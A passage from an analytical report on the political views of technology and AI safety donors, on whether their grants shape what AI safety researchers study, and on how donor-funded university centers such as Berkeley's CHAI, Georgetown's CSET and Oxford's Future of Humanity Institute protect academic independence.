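| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
| Millionaires in the public sample | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |
| Democrats in the public sample | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |

In an interview with Stanford's business school, Malhotra summarized the founders' position as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards. This counts against the claim that technology wealth makes people oppose redistribution. It fits the critics' complaint about power better, because a founder can pay higher taxes and still run the company without interference from a union or a regulator. The survey did not ask who should own technology companies or whether voters should have a say in what those companies build, so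 it left a large part of that complaint untested.

### Why founders dislike regulation

Founders have a financial reason to oppose regulation. To test whether this fully explained their views, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. If founders were only defending their own industry, they would have been more likely to call Uber's pricing fair, but 93% called it fair and 96% said the same of the florists' pricing. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

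Another experiment gave a less clear result. People rated, on a four-point scale, how far they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. Some were asked about regulation of business in general, and others about the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. Naming the technology industry raised agreement by 0.28 points among founders and 0.46 among Democratic donors, so founders weren't unusually protective of their own industry by that comparison. But founders' agreement was 0.65 points lower for the pharmaceutical industry than for technology, compared with gaps of 0.54 for Democratic donors and 0.29 for ordinary Democrats, so self-interest may still play some part.

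The researchers think the technology industry attracts people who already like markets. In their March 2018 survey of Stanford undergraduates, 57% of computer science majors chose "redistribute but don't regulate", almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology majors. Few of these students could have had a company to protect, though some may have been thinking about their future careers. On unions, the computer science majors answered like other Democrats, so founders may become hostile to unions through employing people.

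The founders' opinion of government may matter more for philanthropy than their views on taxes. More of them disagreed than agreed that the government does a good job of running programs for the poor, and they preferred that private organizations run publicly funded programs. Someone who wants to help the poor but doubts that the government can has a reason to start a foundation. The same doubt could lead an AI safety donor to fund a private laboratory even if a public one might have done as well.

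### What the richest people in technology write

Most of the founders in the survey had far less money than Moskovitz. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the 100 richest people in technology, as listed by Forbes in 2017. They approached all 100 and got one face-to-face interview, so they turned to what these people had published. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language accounts, and as many tweets from a random sample of American users. They also analyzed the mission statements of 60 foundations and the letters of 17 people who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth.

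Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite believe in meritocracy, sincerely want to make the world a better place and have a "contradictory" relationship with democracy. As evidence of the belief in meritocracy, they report that the rich group used merit-related words in 4,633 tweets, against 2,267 for ordinary users. But their list of merit words includes "great", "value", "plus" and "rate", so a chief executive who tweets that a new product is great would count as a believer in meritocracy. The democracy list has the same problem, since it includes "popular" and any word beginning with "conferenc".

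Brockmann and colleagues base their claim about democracy on which words appeared together in tweets. In both groups, tweets that mentioned money tended to mention power, and tweets that mentioned power tended to mention democracy. Among ordinary users, mentions of money and democracy were also weakly correlated, at 0.05. Among the rich the correlation was 0.01, which the researchers interpret as a denial that the two are connected. They call this denial logically inconsistent, because mentions of money correlate with mentions of power, which in turn correlate with mentions of democracy.

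But two correlations don't generally determine a third. For the rich group, the correlation was 0.21 between money and power and 0.11 between power and democracy. These are compatible with almost any correlation between money and democracy, from about -0.95 to 0.99. And people who seldom mention two subjects in the same tweet haven't denied a link between them.

Neither "state" nor "government" is among the 50 most common words in the foundations' mission statements, although many of these foundations work on education and research, which are largely government responsibilities. This is consistent with the founders' low opinion of government programs in the 2017 survey. But a charity describing its own work has little reason to discuss the government's, and the researchers didn't check whether other rich people's foundations differ. They also acknowledge that public relations staff may have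 written some of the tweets.

### The move to the right

Both studies use material from before the most visible break between technology billionaires and the Democratic Party. According to OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, the two grew close under Barack Obama, when the financial crisis had made Wall Street unpopular and technology entrepreneurs looked like a more innovative alternative. The magazine Compact reports that in 2016 technology industry employees gave Clinton $60 for every dollar they gave Trump.

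By 2024, many of the richest technology donors had switched to the Republicans. FlowingData (2025), quoting a Washington Post analysis of political gifts by the 100 wealthiest Americans, describes a rebellion against the Biden administration's criticism and policing of the industry. Republicans had courted these donors by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation.

Most people around the founders who moved to the right did not follow them. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector still went to Democrats in that election cycle, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump. Workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple also overwhelmingly backed Democrats, according to the Benton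 Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*.

The 2017 survey offers one explanation. Founders who agreed with Democrats about taxes and with Republicans about regulation could easily support Democrats while Obama left their industry mostly alone. That became harder when Biden's government sued Google and tried to regulate cryptocurrency and AI. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) gives a similar account and adds a conjecture that founders had also moved right over Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech. Malhotra said he had no survey evidence for the conjecture.

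Other writers disagree about the causes. McGillis (2026) argues that the break began before Biden. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026) reviews a book by Jacob Silverman that traces the break to libertarian beliefs, culture-war grievances and ambitions for cryptocurrency. A writer for UnHerd thinks these billionaires have interests rather than an ideology and have already started moving back toward the center.

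If UnHerd is right, technology founders' political donations are a poor guide to their beliefs. Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after the election, too late to affect the result but in time to win goodwill. Repeating the 2017 survey could show whether founders who now back Republicans still want higher taxes on the rich, which their donations can't show. In 2024 The New York Review of Books still described Trumpism as a minority tendency among the technology elite, but a few billionaires can outspend a larger number of millionaires.

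### The people who fund AI safety

The few people who provide most of the money for AI safety may not resemble the average founder. They clearly differ on regulation, which the typical founder opposed in 2017, because they pay for advocacy to restrict one of the industry's most profitable products. So the survey's best evidence for the critics comes from a question on which these donors differ from most founders.

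Moskovitz and Tuna fit the liberal part of the pattern among technology founders. In September 2016 they pledged $20 million to help Clinton and other Democrats defeat Trump, and they have given heavily to Democrats since. Their grants on economic policy and mass incarceration are also consistent with liberal views. None of this suggests they oppose redistribution.

When they announced the 2016 gift, Moskovitz wrote that they had reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections, but they gave anyway because they thought the election was important enough. This is better evidence of a contradictory relationship with democracy than word counts from tweets. Their reasoning also resembles the argument that high enough stakes can justify undemocratic power.

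Tallinn is Estonian and Buterin is Canadian. US law bars foreigners without permanent residence from giving to candidates, so US campaign records are of little use for judging the two men's politics. Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which sets him apart from founders who dislike regulation.

Buterin has thought more than most donors about how to limit the influence of wealth. In 2018 he and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to fund public goods, now called quadratic funding. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual gifts, and a central fund pays whatever the gifts don't cover. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. The number of supporters affects the total much more than the wealth of any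 one of them. In 2024 Buterin warned cryptocurrency investors against backing politicians only because they favored cryptocurrency. But when he gave his Shiba Inu coins to the Future of Life Institute, he chose the recipient himself, as other big donors do.

Some earlier donors fit the critics' description much better. Thiel, an early backer of MIRI, wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Musk helped Trump win a second term. Neither is a major funder of AI safety today, and Thiel's views do not explain grants that Moskovitz paid for.

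Public records can be an unreliable guide to a donor's politics. Bankman-Fried was among the largest Democratic donors in the 2022 elections, but after FTX collapsed he said he had given about as much to Republicans through groups that don't name their donors.

Since Coefficient's staff choose most of its grants, their politics may matter more than the couple's. Many people in the field come from effective altruism, which leans strongly left. Of 2,078 people who took the movement's 2024 survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or center left and 4.5% on the right. Another 7% were libertarians. Alignment researchers are somewhat less left-wing. In a separate survey of about 125 of them, 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and only four were conservatives.

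Both surveys relied on people who chose to take part, so the percentages are rough. The labels are also a poor guide to respondents' views on the questions in dispute. Many Democrats in the 2017 survey wanted to tax the rich without tightly regulating business, and effective altruists may be similar. The federal minimum wage was one of the few American policy questions that divided people in a small poll within the movement, with answers ranging from nothing to $15 an hour. *The high-tech elite?* (Be’ery and Epstein, 2025) found that technology workers in Europe were liberal on the whole but were neither a uniform group nor completely distinct from everyone else.

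### How to find out what safety donors believe

A survey of AI safety donors and grantmakers, matched with the grants they make, could settle much of this. It could reuse the 2017 questions on taxes, unions and regulation to compare respondents with other founders. It would also need questions about AI, such as who should own AI companies, whether voters or experts should decide how fast the technology advances, and how much influence donors should have over these decisions.

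There are too few major donors for an average to mean much, so the donors would have to answer publicly. Grantmakers could answer in confidence to an outside researcher. The most useful comparison would be between grantmakers at the same funder, who share a budget and strategy. If those who favor public control of AI recommend more grants for work on it, their beliefs affect where the money goes. If they recommend the same mix as everyone else, the funder's strategy or the supply of proposals better explains where the money goes.

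To test whether grantmakers are biased against political projects, a researcher would need to see rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Fictional proposals could fill some of the gaps. Grantmakers would rate pairs of proposals with similar costs and equally good teams, one to test AI models for dangerous behavior and the other to design a system of public ownership. A consistent preference for the first would not prove bias, because testing models might prevent more harm. The researcher would also have to ask grantmakers for their reasons and check whether they demanded stronger evidence from the political project.

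## Whether donors decide what AI safety researchers study

Donors strongly influence which AI risks people study, because they choose whom to pay and announce which problems they care about. It is much less clear how many researchers would have picked other questions without the money. None of the main studies of the field compares researchers who received grants with similar researchers who didn't.

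### How grants can steer a field without orders

A donor can change a field's direction by choosing whom to fund. If a donor funds a researcher who already thinks AI could escape human control, that researcher can choose topics freely and still study loss of control. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. With so few grantmakers, a blind spot they share can affect the whole field.

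Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, describes two effects of this kind of giving. Well-funded institutes offer research-only jobs, which attract scholars who would otherwise prefer to study something else. Funders also reward work that appeals to them, so published opinion can drift toward their views even if nobody is trying to please them. Both effects are plausible, but Thorstad only sketches them and doesn't measure either.

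Calls for proposals state more explicitly what donors want studied. In 2025 Open Philanthropy published a *Request for Proposals* for $40 million of technical safety research. A guide for applicants described 21 research areas and about a hundred example projects, which gave researchers with half-formed ideas a good reason to reshape them to fit. The guide also linked to hundreds of existing papers and posts, so it partly reflected what researchers were already doing. In an earlier recruiting post, *New roles on my team*, the head of the technical safety team said the team aimed to "build thriving fields in high priority research areas" through its grants.

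Career programs reach people before they have settled on a topic. MATS pairs newcomers with mentors, and a newcomer is likely to start on something the mentor already studies. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* credits graduates of MATS and similar programs with work on loss of control, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model produces its outputs). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one branch of interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave practical reasons why their colleagues joined in, including that "Students need advisors" and "Funders need grant recipients."

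Donors who offer prizes can influence which questions researchers study, even when they reward answers that challenge their own views. The FTX Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI (Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They add that it funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. This is good evidence that grantees could reach their own conclusions, but all of these projects addressed dangers that the funder already worried about.

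Self-censorship is the hardest influence to detect, because the proposals it prevents are never written. An article in Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who said researchers avoid projects if they expect the company to block publication. Grant applicants could likewise avoid projects they expect a donor to reject, especially if the donor seldom explains its refusals. The article is slight evidence against this, since it is a long criticism of the circle around Coefficient, Transformer's main funder.

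### What studies of the field have found

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the best-known study of the AI safety community in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked how an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, had formed around AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, meaning they observed what members did and how they worked together. Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where Ahmed then worked, lists the four sites they studied: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

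One study of AI safety found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation. Its members had spread into technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and the study identified a risk that they would come to think alike. Career advice, research and prizes reinforced one another. A student could find a problem on a forum, get advice on working on it and then enter a contest about it, all within the same community.

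Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to boost this group. She asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. FTX collapsed, but the community kept growing, so it can't have depended on that one donor. She also said that people on the forums sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, and that the community lacked the disclosure customs that apply to research funded by tobacco companies, for example.

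The study shows how donors' money could spread ideas, but it can't show how much difference the money made, because it is an ethnography of one community with no unfunded group for comparison. Donors may have created the agreement that Ahmed and colleagues observed, or they may have funded people who already agreed. The study may also miss computer scientists who work on safety but never visit the forums.

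Two statistical studies suggest that academic training also keeps people apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reported that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had written on both subjects, so the separation is less complete than the 83% figure suggests. The sample included 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so donors don't seem to have driven ethics out of academic conferences. However, this comparison probably understates how much safety research there is, because two of the 12 conferences specialize in ethics and safety researchers publish much of their work on forums.

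*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about studies that use human subjects. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and collaborated less with other disciplines. A computer scientist may therefore test a model instead of interviewing the people it affects, regardless of who funds the work. Respondents said the main obstacles to these studies were lack of time, funding and access to participants, some of which a donor could remove.

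### What Coefficient pays for

Technical research received 27% of the money Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 45% in 2025, assuming that Coefficient used the same definitions for its technical and overall totals. The rest went to areas including governance, training and public information, though some of the training prepares people to do technical research. Any critic who claims that donors pay for little except technical research is therefore wrong.

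A comparison that includes labor, inequality and concentration of power needs a rule for sorting grants. A simple one gives each grant a single subject, based on the purpose in its public description:

- **Technical:** research or training on how AI systems behave or how to control them.
- **Governance:** work on laws, policy or public institutions.
- **Labor, inequality and power:** work on jobs, on who receives income from AI or owns it, or on the concentration of economic or political power.
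- **Other:** everything else, including general information about AI progress.

The table applies this rule to seven grants from Coefficient or Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Sum | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Technical |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Technical |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Other |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | Governance |
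| GovAI, a policy research group | $3 million | Governance |
| University of Texas at Austin, safety and complexity theory | $1.65 million | Technical |
| UC Berkeley, training in testing AI for weaknesses | $100,000 | Technical |

None of the seven grants falls under labor, inequality and power. They are examples, mostly chosen for their size, so they can't show what share of all grants each subject receives. The rule also misses some work. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* reproduces a record of two grants for general support, and GovAI could spend that money on a study of AI and wages without the record showing it. Coefficient also leaves some politically sensitive grants out of its public records, so a count of those records would probably understate the number of governance grants.

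Projects on concentration of power are especially hard to categorize. Berger and Oehlsen list authoritarian governments using AI to entrench their control among the extreme risks they want to reduce. A project on that risk could count as governance or as work on power, depending on the wording of its description. A project on whether workers should own shares in AI companies would be easier to categorize, but its appeal to this funder would be less obvious.

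Coefficient openly sets an agenda through its stated priorities, which are more informative than seven grants. Berger and Oehlsen write that they focus on the highest-stakes risks, often find proposed rules against smaller harms too restrictive, and are usually skeptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst dangers. A researcher who wants to study wages or workplace surveillance would therefore have to find another funder or connect the subject to catastrophe.

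### The funder's blind spots and PauseAI US's accusation

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) acknowledged that the organization's position was a problem. It said that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving had been slow to act on its view that better AI models made technical safety research more useful, and a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had supported such work before Coefficient Giving caught up. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also wanted most of their money to come from elsewhere.

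The same article makes it hard to say how concentrated the funding was. It estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change, about 20 times as much as on AI safety, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The $168 million that Coefficient committed that year would be only 22% to 37% of that total, and it's hard to find enough other donors to account for the rest. The estimate is probably too high, or it covers a broader range of work. In its call for governance proposals, Open Philanthropy said that each of the other philanthropists it advised gave far less to the issue than it did.

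The sole fundraiser for PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, made a more serious charge in an online discussion, writing that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win and had therefore given the group "the runaround." Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic make the suspicion understandable, but the fundraiser offered no message or document to support it.

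Coefficient has given more ordinary reasons for its refusals in general. Muehlhauser said that another funder often suits a proposal better. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, said that a staff shortage had limited that program and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. None of these statements is about PauseAI US. In its case, a disagreement over policy is a likelier reason than a staff shortage, because Berger and Oehlsen think it very important that democracies keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. Someone who believes that might reject a campaign for a pause without caring which company wins.

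PauseAI US (2024) reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave it nothing in that year's main round, after several smaller grants, and that it had only enough money to last until the end of 2024. The fundraiser later named that fund and the Future of Life Institute among the group's supporters. The group's survival shows that one large donor can't silence an organization that has other backers, but it doesn't show why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) rejected PauseAI US. Supporting the accusation would take evidence that Coefficient rejected groups that threatened Anthropic while funding equally strong groups that didn't.

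### Does research follow the money?

A July 2026 history of AI safety research directions suggests that donors often don't decide what researchers study. It covers 323 events since 2005 and compares grants with the number of papers on each subject. Interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the history records only about $1 million in grants for that work. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field's average. Governance showed the opposite pattern, with high funding relative to its number of papers.

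The history left $84 million of grants without a specific subject, and if a tenth of that paid for interpretability, the figure of 37 would fall to about four. The history also covers only 79 grants in total, while Coefficient alone made more than 200 for technical safety in its recent expansion. The history's governance figures, which show yearly grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, omit the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave to Georgetown's center in 2019. A count of academic preprints would also miss the many policy papers that think tanks publish on their own websites.

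The better evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and the history found no grants specifically for them. Companies had adopted the method as a standard way to train commercial models, so researchers had plenty of reasons to study it without a donor's help. Commercial money also reached interpretability, where one company, Goodfire, raised $50 million from investors.

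A delay between funding and papers is also compatible with donor influence, since a new governance institute has to hire people before they can publish. If the papers come first, the donor may be following researchers' interests. Campos and Schiff describe a shift after 2015, led by people from effective altruism, including Karnofsky, from the theoretical work associated with MIRI toward experiments on real AI systems. Open Philanthropy's money helped this happen, but AI systems were also becoming good enough to experiment on.

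The history's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 does not fit the figures for the years since. In its own list of grants, $415 million, or 54%, came from philanthropy and $339 million, or 44%, from governments. The government figure includes budgets that Canada spread over five years and Australia over four. Coefficient committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. Even if governments had spent their entire $339 million in those two years, they would have supplied less than 40% of the combined government and Coefficient total. Adding two years of the British institute's budget, at about £50 million a year, would still leave governments below Coefficient.

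Governments may have provided the most money in 2023, if all of the £100 million Britain announced that year for an AI taskforce counts toward 2023. Since then they have probably provided a large minority. Coefficient projects more than $1 billion for 2026, which would reduce governments' share unless they also increased their funding quickly.

More public money might not change the research agenda. According to Coefficient Giving, national AI safety institutes use tests of AI models' hacking and biology skills that it helped fund, and Britain's institute works on methods that Redwood pioneered. Open Philanthropy also put $5 million into a $20 million safety program at the US National Science Foundation. Governments may have adopted these projects simply because they were good.

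### How to measure donors' influence

FTX's collapse in November 2022 offers a natural experiment, because it cut off grants for reasons unrelated to the research. A researcher could compare the subjects of papers written in the two years before and after the collapse by two groups: people who lost promised money, and people whose Future Fund grants had already been paid in full and who didn't have to return them.

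If work on catastrophic risk fell from 60% to 40% of papers among researchers who lost funding, and from 60% to 55% among those who kept it, the loss of funding would account for about 15 percentage points of the drop. The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and the release changed what almost everyone in AI was working on.

This test could still miss the influence of donors as a group. If a donor with similar priorities replaced the lost money, researchers could have kept the same subjects to please the new donor. Beckstead did encourage people who had been preparing entries for the Future Fund's prize to submit them to Open Philanthropy's contest instead. The Future Fund's identifiable AI safety grants also came to only about $19 million, so they may have supported too few researchers for the test to detect a modest effect.

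Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals could be used to test whether funding changes what researchers study. Applicants who narrowly won a grant should resemble those who narrowly missed one, so if the two groups later studied different subjects, the funding would probably be the reason. Comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers could also show whether applicants had changed their plans to fit the call's 21 areas. Coefficient has the rejected proposals and could give them to an outside researcher in confidence.

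## Donor-funded university centers and academic independence

Several of the best-known AI safety groups started inside universities, whose hiring rules and tenured staff can protect researchers from their funders. How well this protection works depends on the terms of each gift.

### The centers and their donors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell would not have planned to announce such a center without substantial new money, and no other large funder was apparent. A larger grant followed in 2021 (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*).

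Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises policymakers on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the center's launch in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Within about two years, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and some former staff were working for Congress and the National Security Council.

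Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology author. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by a former member, is the main source for its later history. Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* covers the largest award.

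Cambridge has two donor-funded centers. Tallinn gave the money to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funds the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes a ten-year grant shared with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

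Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, has given far more than any of these donors, but not mainly for AI safety. In October 2018, MIT News announced his gift for a new college of computing. Most of his Oxford gift paid for a humanities building with a concert hall and a theater. The building also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025).

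| Recipient | Donor | Date | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $12 million over five years | Good Ventures |
| CSET, Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Open Philanthropy |
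| CSET, Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | January and August 2021 | $46.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Oxford Martin School | 2006 to 2014 | £2.5 million | Sandberg |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | Sandberg |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | July 2018 | Up to £13.4 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
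| Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | December 2015 | £10 million over ten years | Price |
| Schwarzman College of Computing, MIT | Stephen Schwarzman | October 2018 | $350 million | MIT News |
| Schwarzman Centre, Oxford | Stephen Schwarzman | From June 2019 | £185 million | University of Oxford |

### Which terms protect a center

Control of appointments matters most, because a donor who picks the researchers has little need to interfere with what they write. The University of Oxford (2024) reserves the right in its donor charter to nominate candidates and run the selection for any post a donor pays for. Cambridge went further by publishing part of its contract with the investor Christopher Rokos, who funded a school of government. The University of Cambridge's *Rokos School of Government additional information* shows that the university alone sets the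 criteria for academic posts, and that the donor can't dictate the direction of research or control publication. Without the term on publication, a donor could suppress results even with no say over what the center studied.

Even this clause's protections apply only "save as provided in this Agreement", so an outsider would have to read the whole contract to know the exceptions. Oxford disclosed less about Schwarzman's gift. Jacob (2019) reported in *Too Close for Comfort* that a non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations and that the university refused to publish its ethical review, arguing that disclosure would disadvantage it in competing for donors. Jacob belonged to a group that had signed an open letter against the gift. Because of the secrecy, outsiders have to rely on Oxford's word that the terms were good, though secrecy alone doesn't show otherwise.

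How long a gift lasts also affects independence. If a donor endows a center with £10 million and the center spends 4% a year, it has £400,000 a year indefinitely, and the donor can't take the money back after an unwelcome report. The same £10 million spent over five years provides £2 million a year, but the center's leaders must then ask for more. An endowment therefore gives a center more security but a much smaller staff. Cambridge's existential risk center, CSER, now has a professorship endowed by the software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, CSER's co-founder Martin Rees calls the professorship "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". The professor will not need Feinberg's approval for any conclusion, though the post's subject, global risk, is one of Feinberg's own concerns.

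In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if the center's director, Matheny, left. By 2021, Dewey Murdick was running the center and Open Philanthropy was giving it more money. Murdick said that experts shaped the research agenda and that the funding freed them from short-term deliverables (CSET). The case suggests that Open Philanthropy would not drop a center as soon as it lost the leader it had backed, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a new leader took the center in a direction the funder disliked.

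A center with several funders can more easily survive the loss of one. CSET's *Funding Policy* names Open Philanthropy as the center's only donor of $10 million or more, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors. The largest donors in 2025 were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Apple and Nvidia gave smaller amounts. CSET has become less dependent on a single philanthropist, but it now gets more of its money from companies with a commercial interest in the policies it studies.

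Donor funding gave researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute more independence than academic funding did, contrary to the assumption that universities protect research and donors threaten it. Sandberg recalls that in the early years staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics because academic funders would pay for them. He credits Open Philanthropy's "generous and unrestricted" money with letting them choose their own questions. "Unrestricted" is an exaggeration, since Open Philanthropy earmarked its 2018 award for AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy, and made part of it conditional on hiring.

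The university then limited what the institute could do with the money. The 2018 award was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but much of it went unspent. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg, a former employee, blames bureaucracy and says it once took 308 emails to make a small grant available after both the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty may have had reasons that he leaves out. Still, a rich donor could not keep the institute open against the faculty's wishes. The institute's AI governance team had left in 2021 and become GovAI, an independent organization. It was no longer subject to the faculty's restrictions, but it also lost whatever protection from donors a university provides.

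### A donor's role in appointments at George Mason

The best-documented case of a donor taking part in academic appointments comes from George Mason University, a public university in Virginia. Its president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote in 2014 that donors did not decide whom the university hired. In April 2018, after a former student's public records request, the university released agreements that gave the Charles Koch Foundation a say in hiring.

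CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that, under the agreements, the foundation paid the salaries of professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. The donors named two of the five members of the committee that chose the professors. The foundation had similar rights on advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who didn't meet the agreement's standards.

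Cabrera emphasized that donors never had control, and that all but the earliest agreement left the final decision to the university's own procedures. But if a five-member committee decides by majority, the donor's two members can have considerable influence, because a candidate they support needs only one of the other three votes, while a candidate they oppose needs all three. Cabrera conceded that the agreements fell short of the independence he expected. The foundation replied that they were "old and inactive" and that its newer agreements contained no such terms.

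A later gift, for renaming the law school in 2016, gave the donor influence through yearly payments that could be withheld. UnKoch My Campus' *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed*, published by a group that campaigns against Koch funding, describes a $20 million pledge from an anonymous donor, paid at $4 million a year. Each payment depended on whether the donor and an outside organization judged, in their "sole and absolute discretion", that the school was still pursuing an agreed mission. The school also had to tell them immediately if its dean changed. A donor with these rights can influence hiring without a seat on the hiring committee, because the dean knows that an appointment the donor dislikes could cost the school $4 million.

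Donors other than the Koch Foundation also had such terms in their agreements with George Mason University. An internal review of hundreds of gifts marked 29 agreements for further attention, according to UnKoch My Campus' *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018). One agreement put the donors on the search committee for a post on Islam and globalization. Another let a foundation end its grant if Bob Inglis, who directed a program on free-market responses to climate change, left his job. The university tightened its donor rules in 2019 (Barakat, *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch*, 2019).

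Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its Berkeley and Georgetown grants mention no right to choose staff, but they are summaries, not contracts. They also suggest that it might not want such a right because it already trusted the centers' leaders. It considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of, and it believed Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined CSET's founding team and became its interim executive director in 2025. Philanthropists normally choose a leader before a center exists and leave later appointments to the university. Their choice can still influence those appointments for years, because leaders tend to hire people whose work they value.

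George Mason's administrators had denied for years that Koch money restricted academic freedom, and the terms of the agreements came out only through a records request. Berkeley is also a public university, so anyone could request its agreements under California's public records law. Georgetown is private and could choose whether to disclose its contracts.

### Cremer's account of fearing funders

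Researchers who fear for their next grant may censor themselves even if the donor has no formal power over them. Cremer and Kemp described such fears in 2021 when they released "Democratising Risk", a critique of the dominant outlook in existential risk research. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over it.

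Cremer and Kemp had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they expected to be skeptical. Cremer wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, privately warned them that criticizing the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said some people tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Others thanked the pair privately but did not want to be associated with the arguments. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified.

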